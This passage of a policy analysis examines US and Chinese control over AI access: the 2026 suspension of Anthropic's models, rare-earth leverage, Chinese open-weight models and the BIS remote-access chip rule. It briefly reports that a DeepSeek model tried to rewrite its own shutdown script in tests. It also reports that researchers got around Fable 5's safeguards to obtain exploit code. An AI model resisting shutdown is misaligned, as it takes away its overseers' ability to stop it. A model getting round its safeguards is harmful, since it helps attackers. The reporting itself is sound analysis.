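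The partnership is mainly a response to dependence on China, and it does not protect its members from American restrictions. Japan and Britain were among the countries that lost access to two American AI models in June 2026. Singapore is one of five countries whose companies now need a license for advanced chips under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS issued the rule on November 16, the day Commerce named the 33 consortia, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

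### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a country can use its central place in a global network against others. They argued that many networks become more centralized as they grow. Newcomers connect to whichever bank, exchange or cable already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Economists had often expected trade networks to spread power around, because everyone in them needs everyone else.

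A government with authority over a hub gains two kinds of power. It can observe what passes through the hub and learn what its rivals are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut a rival out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, which left them with few ways to move money abroad.

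Both effects require a network whose hubs are hard to replace and a government with legal authority over those hubs. Surveillance also requires that the hub hold useful information and that the government be able to demand it. Exclusion requires that the government be able to force the hub to refuse a customer, and that the customer have no good alternative. A government may have one power without the other. Farrell and Newman found, for example, that the United States was well placed to monitor internet traffic but lacked comparable means of cutting countries off from the internet.

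AI meets these conditions to different degrees, depending on what the customer buys.

| Form of access | What the hub can observe | What happens after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| A model run by its developer | Customers' requests and the model's answers | Access ends at once |
| Chips rented from a cloud company | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses | Access ends at once, though the customer may keep its own models |
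| Chips delivered to the customer | Who bought them, and whatever the license requires the buyer to report | Existing chips keep working, but no new ones arrive |

Surveillance is easiest when the developer runs the model. Anthropic keeps data from customers of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A 2018 law lets American authorities with a warrant make American companies hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. A foreign ministry that used the model to draft its negotiating positions would have to consider that American authorities might demand its data, though the law does not mean they have asked for any of the data Anthropic keeps.

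Chips reveal much less about their owner's work, although license conditions can change that. For example, Qatar's agreement lets BIS check who uses the chips.

Cutting off access is most effective with frontier models. A customer that loses the best American model can often do routine work with an older or foreign one, but it may have no substitute for the most difficult work. Until June 2026, it was uncertain whether the US government had the legal authority to cut customers off. The government had controlled chip exports for years, but it had never used export controls to take a commercial AI model away from existing customers.

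### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees.

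Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next weeks. On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad.

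The controls lasted 18 days. They did not affect Anthropic's older models, and customers had used the new ones for only three days, so few could have come to rely on them. The controls probably did little practical damage compared with the alarm they caused.

The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details in writing. According to Anthropic, officials were responding to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most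 advanced models and to provide computing power for government research.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government never published its own evidence. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the order denied foreigners help they could get from a Chinese company.

Restricting the models by nationality also seems an odd response to this danger, because an American criminal could have used the same method. The government may have used the power it had. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Trump had signed an order ten days earlier under which developers could choose whether to submit models for government vetting before release. Export controls let officials act the same day, and they apply to foreigners. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government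 also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful models more widely rather than quarreling with one company.

The order is weak evidence about *p*, the probability that the United States would share after winning, because a government that intended to share AI's benefits might have issued a similar order if it believed the model was dangerous. It is stronger evidence about how secure anyone's access is. According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy received no exemption, although they share intelligence with the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that if these countries can lose access in an afternoon, a promise to a former rival would be no more secure.

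### How allies reacted

The German broadcaster DW reported that experts and allies were stunned to discover an American "kill switch". Europeans called the order a "wake-up call", according to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Banks, law firms and government offices had been rushing to adopt the software. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier let 200 institutions in 15 countries test a preview of Mythos for vulnerabilities. Such institutions lost a tool for defending their systems when they lost access to the newest model. An analysis from CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, also argued that the order hurt defenders and helped Chinese competitors.

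Governments were more restrained in public. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France a few days later. The Edge Singapore reported that their draft statement promised only to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI. Allies that depend on American protection had reasons to avoid another dispute.

The news also reached China, whose trust a lead-then-share strategy depends on. On June 15, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026) that American allies were speeding up their plans for AI sovereignty.

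### China's chokepoint

China showed in 2025 that it could cut American industry off from rare earths, too. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. They are not especially rare, but separating them is difficult and polluting, and China does about 90 percent of the world's refining. It also makes more than 90 percent of the strongest magnets.

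On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Licenses came slowly, and Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May. European manufacturers also stopped some production lines, although the dispute was with Washington. Applicants complained that Chinese officials wanted details of their products and customers, so the licensing system gave Beijing some ability to monitor companies as well as cut off their supplies.

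In October, China responded to the affiliates rule by adding five more metals to its export controls. It also announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese license even for some goods made outside China, if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. This requirement closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips. China planned to review exports case by case if they were for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. The truce that followed suspended these rules, but China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

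China therefore has a chokepoint of its own. As long as American factories need Chinese magnets, Beijing can withhold them if the United States breaks a promise. This weakens the view that China would be helpless after accepting a slower pace in AI.

That leverage may not last. In 2010 China apparently restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat, and Japan reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade or so. The United States has started to do the same. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to be able to make 10,000 tons of magnets a year. China makes well over 200,000, so the United States will depend on it for years. But Beijing cannot count on that dependence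 lasting as long as a promise to share AI's benefits would have to.

### What buyers do about it

A country that fears a cutoff can buy its own chips, use several suppliers or develop its own models. Governments had begun to do all of this before June 2026, so the order against Anthropic reinforced an existing trend.

Owning chips, usually called sovereign computing, is the most expensive option. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It has since expanded the plan. South Korea's government and four of its large companies agreed in October 2025 to obtain more than 260,000 chips from Nvidia. India's national program roughly doubled its supply during 2025, to about 38,000 chips.

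Nearly all of these chips are American designs. A country that buys them exchanges a service that Washington can stop immediately for equipment that will keep working for several years, although it will still need American permission to buy replacements. The equipment offers real protection against an 18-day suspension, but much less against a long embargo. The country also needs a model to run on the chips, and a foreign developer may refuse to provide one.

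Buying chips from several companies doesn't protect a buyer from export controls if the same government regulates them all. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which protect it if one of them runs short of chips. But all three are American, and BIS could stop all their shipments with one rule.

Some buyers have looked for suppliers outside the United States. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. Its chief prosecutor had reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft denied stopping its services to the court. French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies, according to The News International. European alternatives are limited, however, since European companies held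 only about 15 percent of Europe's cloud market in 2025.

A made-up example shows why most customers add a second supplier without leaving the first. Suppose an American AI service is worth 10 a year to a customer, a weaker local service is worth 6, and keeping the local one ready as a backup costs 0.5 a year. If the American service fails for a whole year, the backup saves the customer 6, so it is worth paying for if the chance of such a failure is above about 8 percent a year. In an 18-day suspension, the backup would save only about 0.3, which is less than it costs. Customers who pay for one after June 2026 must fear a longer suspension, or losses that continue after service resumes.

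### Whether mutual dependence makes promises safer

The seller also loses business if it cuts off customers who depend on it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models, and that lasting restrictions could harm the whole American AI industry. If the loss is large enough, it would work like the treaty penalty described earlier, and even a withholder would keep a promise to share.

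The June order gives this argument some support. Washington cut off the whole world, the most expensive kind of cutoff, and reversed itself in less than three weeks. But Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards by then, so the government may have lifted the controls because it thought the danger had passed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

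The argument is weakened by the fact that the government decides whether to cut off access, while the company loses the sales, as SWIFT and the rare-earth controls also show. Officials care about the AI industry, which pays taxes and supports the stock market, but they may accept losses that no company would choose.

Cutting off one country is also far cheaper than cutting off everyone. Suppose American companies earn $100 billion a year from 50 countries, or $2 billion from each. Shutting out one country costs $2 billion. If the other 49 get worried and move a tenth of their purchases elsewhere, that costs another $9.8 billion. Most of any single customer's protection therefore comes from how the others react, and they can react only if they have alternatives to American suppliers. A country that builds its own data centers or pays for a local supplier makes American promises more believable,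 because breaking them would cost American companies more, though it may look as if the country distrusts the United States.

China would get less of this protection than almost any other country. The American developers with the best models already sell very little to China, and Anthropic refuses to serve companies under Chinese control, so these developers would lose hardly any existing business if China were cut off. Other customers might not be alarmed either. Germany and Japan were alarmed in June because they had thought of themselves as friends of the United States. If Washington stopped sharing AI's benefits with China, they could tell themselves that China was a special case and keep buying.

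## Open-weight models as a rival offer of access

Since January 2025, Chinese open-weight models have been the main alternative in advanced AI for customers who fear an American cutoff. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes their weights as free to download, use and modify, so even governments that could not count on an American license can get them.

### What a third country receives

Once a country has a copy of an open-weight model, neither the developer nor the developer's government can take it back. The developer also loses most of its control over how people use the model, because the safety filters on its own servers do not come with the download (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The country can run the model on its own machines, where no foreign company sees the questions, and can train it further. In 2025, AI Singapore, a national research program, built a model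 for Southeast Asian languages by further training Alibaba's Qwen.

The copy also comes with whatever the developer trained into it. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. Skilled engineers can undo part of this. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had avoided because of Chinese censorship.

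Running R1 still takes chips. The model has 671 billion parameters, most of them stored in one byte each, so it needs about 671 gigabytes of fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so R1 needs at least nine, or in practice two servers with eight each. Those 16 chips are less than 1 percent of what one company could have imported each year as small orders under the AI diffusion rule. Serving many users takes far more chips, and Webster says the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

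Most of the chips suitable for running open-weight models are American designs. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's processors, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That could eventually let a country avoid American hardware, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China.

A country with no chips can rent an open model from a cloud company. Many companies can host the same weights, so a customer that loses one host can move to another and keep its model. With a closed model, every host needs the developer's permission.

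| | Open-weight model on the country's own chips | American company's service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at first, then mainly electricity and staff | Little at first, then a charge for every use |
| Quality | Some months behind the best | The best available |
| Control | The country sets the rules and can alter the model | The developer sets the rules and may keep records |
| After a cutoff | The model keeps working, but American chips are hard to replace | Access ends at once |

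Cost alone rarely justifies buying the chips. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. In a hypothetical example, an American service charges $5 per million tokens, a cloud provider charges $0.50 for an open model, and owning a server costs $120,000 a year. A ministry with 10,000 employees who each use 10,000 tokens a day, 240 days a year, needs 24 billion tokens a year. It would pay $120,000 for either the American service or its own server, but $12,000 for the rented open model. Owning the server makes sense only if privacy and protection from a cutoff are worth another $108,000 a year.

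### The distance from the best closed models

Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights 12 days later. By December 3 the model led all open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Its main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM models and Alibaba's Qwen.

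Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models depend on the test. The research organization Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. The average gap on its index of many tests was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose data developers cannot access. The private tests are probably the better guide for a buyer, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not.

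How much the lag matters depends on the work. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that open models make a task dramatically cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open models to spread mostly in repetitive automation. An eight-month lag might hardly affect a clinic that wants summaries of patient records, but it might matter to a laboratory looking for new drugs.

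### Who uses them

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people in third countries use Chinese open models. Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that Chinese developers' models made up about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' models. But one download may serve a million people or none, and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

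More recent figures suggest a larger Chinese lead but are weaker evidence about other countries. On November 30, 2026, the Chinese outlet Yicai reported in a headline that Chinese models received nine times as many weekly calls as foreign models. A call is one request to a model, so the figure does not measure customers or money. It also does not separate users in China from users abroad, and it probably leaves out models that people run privately.

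The best country-level evidence covers only DeepSeek. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use at 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, and found that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its estimates probably reflect people using a free chatbot more than governments running their own copies. Still, DeepSeek seems to do best where American services are unavailable, restricted or expensive. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, can switch off its chatbot, so the chatbot's users have less secure access than people who have downloaded the weights.

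### American open-weight models

American companies led in open models before Chinese ones did. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, was the first open model to approach the frontier, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. But in July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published as AI approached superintelligence. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August, its first open language models since 2019. Google publishes the Gemma models, and Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models, publishes Nemotron.

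Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes a practice of publishing the weights of its old flagship models. Webster writes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, but that is too sweeping, since Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in 2025 after replacing the model.

The US government has mostly encouraged open release. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) said that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards, and that the government should support them while letting developers decide whether to release their models openly. According to Caixin Global (2025), the Biden administration left open models out of the diffusion rule's control on weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threats. American policy therefore allows companies to share models irrevocably, but those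 with the best models rarely do.

Publishing older American models would make the United States' promise to share more believable, with little sacrifice. If Chinese open models are only four months behind, a year-old American model would give rivals few general abilities they could not already download. It might still give them dangerous skills in a particular field, and the weights belong to companies rather than the government. But publishing is the kind of irrevocable step that Kydd's theory of reassurance calls for, and Washington has not asked companies to take it.

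### China's offer to developing countries

China has built a diplomatic program around openness. In July 2025, three days after President Trump signed the order creating the American AI exports program, Premier Li Qiang addressed an AI conference in Shanghai. At the conference, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that supported open-source communities and called for helping developing countries obtain data centers, computing power and training. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

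Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement on July 16, 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. Xinhua lists the organization's aims as cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but does not mention any duty for members to provide chips, models or money. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* would have imposed such a duty.

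China has promised only modest help so far. In 2024 it sponsored a United Nations resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries and pledged to hold ten training programs for them by the end of 2025. These programs don't supply the computers a country needs to run Kimi, and China's shortage of advanced chips limits how much hardware it can offer.

WAICO members may soon find it easier to get AI technology from China. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Xinhua report, 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who said that China would make it easier to export the technology to members for capacity building and technology sharing. That would give Beijing its own group of favored countries. China would presumably set the terms, and could change them.

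### Generosity or a good way to catch up

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Webster notes that DeepSeek's release brought the attention start-ups need to attract investment and talent, and that people who use Qwen may buy more from Alibaba's cloud business. The chip controls add another reason, because a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model. The company needs fewer chips for customers if others run its models on their own machines. Beijing benefits too, since cheap Chinese models put pressure on the prices American companies charge.

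A company that trails its competitors gives up little by publishing its model's weights, because few customers would pay a high price for the model, while a company in the lead gives up a great deal. The table uses invented figures and starts from a 0.30 probability that a developer is generous, meaning that it would share even if it had to give up a great deal.

| Act | Probability from a generous developer | Probability from a commercial one | Belief afterwards |
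|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing developer publishes | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Leading developer publishes | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Leading developer keeps its model closed | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The informative cases are therefore those in which a Chinese developer catches up. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not release the weights. Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. It has long given away smaller models and sold access to its largest ones, which suggests that it withheld Qwen4-Max's weights as part of an existing commercial strategy rather than because it had caught up.

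DeepSeek's new policy is a better test because it sets out in advance what would happen if the company caught up with the leading closed models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy, published on December 3. The company will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model under standard procedures if it is weaker than the best open one in an area. A model that matches the best open one but not the best closed ones needs extra safeguards, tests without external filters and approval from an ethics committee. If a model matches the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish it only after documenting a safety margin below its limits for unacceptable risk.

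DeepSeek will therefore find it hardest to publish when publishing would be most generous. It cites safety as its reason, and a generous developer might well adopt the same policy. But the company relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses, so outsiders may not be able to tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead and keep their best models closed, while most of the Chinese companies that publish theirs are behind. Being ahead or behind may explain that difference better than national character does. A third country therefore has little reason to assume that China would stay open if it took the lead. A strategy of taking the lead first and sharing later has the same problem, because whoever leads has the most to lose by sharing.

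### What Beijing can stop

The Chinese government can prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, as Webster points out, and in 2026 it considered doing so. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to top models. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, the limits might cover open as well as closed models, and officials might make leaking a company's model technology a national security offense. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, and advised users to stop assuming that every new release would be open.

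The draft rules of October 16 were milder. The commerce and science ministries proposed to control 23 AI technologies but exempted anything already public through open release or academic papers, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Beijing could hardly do otherwise, since it cannot recall files already copied around the world. The spokesperson quoted by 谢 and 黄 promised automatic licenses for new open releases and said companies would usually get them as soon as they applied.

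China would still ban exports of models trained on what it classifies as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. As general models get better at writing such code, this ban could give officials grounds to stop their release.

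Companies already have to register some transfers. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said in October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad. The public comment period on the draft closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules by early December.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through an app, a website or a programming interface. Like Washington under the diffusion rule, Beijing restricts services less than transfers of the underlying technology. It has promised to approve most open releases, but they would still need licenses, and even if those are automatic at first, the government could later make them harder to get.

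A country that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can therefore be sure of having that model in ten years, but not of getting its successor. If releases stopped now and closed models kept improving, a country four months behind would be 16 months behind a year later. China has a commitment problem with future models much like the American one. Its offer still requires less trust than a lead-then-share strategy, because the recipient gets each model immediately and gives up nothing in advance.

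### The case against irrevocable release

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, even if it later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability. This is the main worry of Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations in the Council's June 2026 interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. He expects a Chinese company to match Anthropic's Mythos fairly soon and, judging by current practice, to publish the weights, which would give every criminal organization a powerful hacking tool. He thinks Washington focuses too much on staying ahead of China and hardly at all on this kind of proliferation.

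The evidence supports part of his forecast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. RANE judged in July that the earlier GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. However, Webster cites a US–UK government assessment from the same month that rated leading Chinese models significantly behind in offensive ability. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, which may explain part of the difference.

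Some protections remain in a model after it is downloaded. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but the previous model had scored only 33 percent. External filters can make a larger difference, but they are not part of the download. According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organization Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40 percent with them off.

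Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can use a downloaded model to look for flaws in its own software without showing them to a foreign company, and it keeps the model if Washington suspends an American service, as it did in June 2026. How quickly people install fixes probably determines whether defenders or attackers gain more. The Firefox result suggests that attackers can now act before many users update.

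The danger of releasing weights makes it harder to infer a leader's motives from a refusal to publish them. A leader that wanted to share AI's benefits might still withhold its strongest model's weights because it could never take them back, and offer a service instead. But open weights are a convincing gift for the same reason. For the most powerful models, the leader may be unable to make an offer that is both safe and trusted by others.

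Mallaby would accept somewhat looser chip controls if that persuaded China to join a nonproliferation agreement. Such a deal could improve China's access to American technology but leave other countries with fewer advanced models they can keep.

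## The remote-access rule and whether benefits can be shared without capability

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes chips, and Chinese companies have rented many of their chips in data centers abroad. A BIS rule restricting those rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is evidence about whether a leader can deny a rival frontier capability and still share AI's benefits, as every lead-then-share strategy assumes.

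### What the rule restricts

According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls, and repeated this in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent Chinese companies chips that no one could legally ship to China. BIS now says it is aligning its treatment of remote access with its controls on physical shipments.

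The rule limits remote access by controlling chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered, so an owner that switches from Korean customers to Chinese ones may need a license even if it took no part in the original sale.

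Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centers together. It considers them linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue operating without one "face future export restrictions", which matter most to operators who want more American chips.

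BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries. Sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, so it is consistent with both fear of diversion and greed.

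BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The Megaspeed scandal may explain why the rule was issued in haste. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could change. China's Commerce Ministry has already warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

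### What 760 chips can do

At 15,800 TPP each, the threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. The table compares it with what several tasks require.

| Task | Approximate H100s | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Running one copy of DeepSeek's R1 | 16 | 0.02 |
| Serving all of DeepSeek's users in early 2025 | 1,800 | 2.4 |
| Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months | 32,000 | 42 |

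The threshold is far too low for training a frontier model. Even running continuously at 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. They could repeat the training of the model underlying R1 in about five months, but that model dates from December 2024.

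Serving users takes much less. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it processed about 776 billion tokens in a day on roughly 1,800 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that efficiency, 760 chips could give 32 million people 10,000 tokens a day each, the amount each ministry employee used in the earlier example. That is a large service, but a small one for a country of 1.4 billion. The chips could serve fewer people running AI agents that work on a task for hours, because these use far more tokens than a chatbot.

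According to the text Johnson quotes, the rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". But the threshold also applies to other uses, though Stan reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s to recommend videos would presumably be exempt, while one that used them to read medical scans would push its data center over the limit.

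BIS could have chosen a narrower rule, such as a threshold ten times higher. Chinese companies could then have run a service several times the size of DeepSeek's, but would still have needed about a year to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that cloud companies could instead classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

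Neither alternative would clearly satisfy a government that fears the customer. With ten times as many chips, a customer could repeat the training of R1's underlying model in about two weeks, which would leave time for many experiments. Developers also increasingly train models by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, which can look much like serving users to an outside observer. A leader that intended to share AI's benefits might therefore have chosen the same low limit.

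The rule weakens an argument in Washington's favor, that the controls are aimed at frontier capability rather than at AI's benefits. Until November, one of the better signs of this was that Chinese companies were free to rent advanced chips, but now they can count only on smaller rentals.

### Four levels of access

How much the rule costs ordinary people in China depends on what they need from the United States. A leader can give another country access to AI at four levels:

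1. finished products, such as medicines that AI helped to discover
2. use of a model that the provider runs
3. computing power, with which the recipient can run and adapt models of its own
4. the means to build frontier models, including very large numbers of the best chips, the equipment to make them, and the best models' weights

Computing power and the means to build models are the upper levels of sharing, where the recipient gains the most independence and the provider loses the most control. The two overlap because the same chips serve both purposes, and the difference is largely in how many chips the recipient gets.

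Dennis and colleagues similarly divide benefit sharing into sharing the resources for developing AI, access to AI systems, and the money made from AI. A recipient could spend the money at any of the four levels. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers international bodies that would spread access, build local skills, and in some cases develop frontier systems for underserved communities.

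Most of this work concerns poorer countries, but Dennis and colleagues also briefly discuss rivals. They suggest that an extremely dominant United States might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that it would respect their fundamental economic and security interests. They expect such a program to face greater political and security obstacles than one for poorer countries. The proposal is close to the second half of a lead-then-share strategy, though it does not offer rivals equality.

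For China, the four levels currently look like this:

| Level | US government policy | American companies' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Ordinary trade, with few AI-related limits | Sell where it is profitable |
| Use of a model | No general ban, but officials can order a suspension | Leading developers exclude China, though some publish open-weight models |
| Computing power | Allows weaker chips and smaller rentals, and licenses some better chips | Sell what the rules allow, though Nvidia has stopped shipping the licensed chips |
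| Means to build frontier models | Bars the best chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Keep their best models' weights secret |

No American export control stops a Chinese hospital from buying a drug because AI helped to design it. Chinese researchers can also use some scientific results for free, including the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins that Google DeepMind and a European laboratory have published. But the controls do cover some research tools. In January 2025 BIS restricted certain laboratory instruments, partly because the data they produce could help train AI models for biology.

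Companies, rather than the US government, impose most of the restrictions on using models. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 China was among the few countries where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main services. The Chinese government also restricts access by blocking ChatGPT and requiring public AI services to register with regulators.

In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred organizations from using its models, wherever they operate, if companies from China or other unsupported regions own more than 50 percent of them (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies might use its models to serve the military or to improve competing AI.

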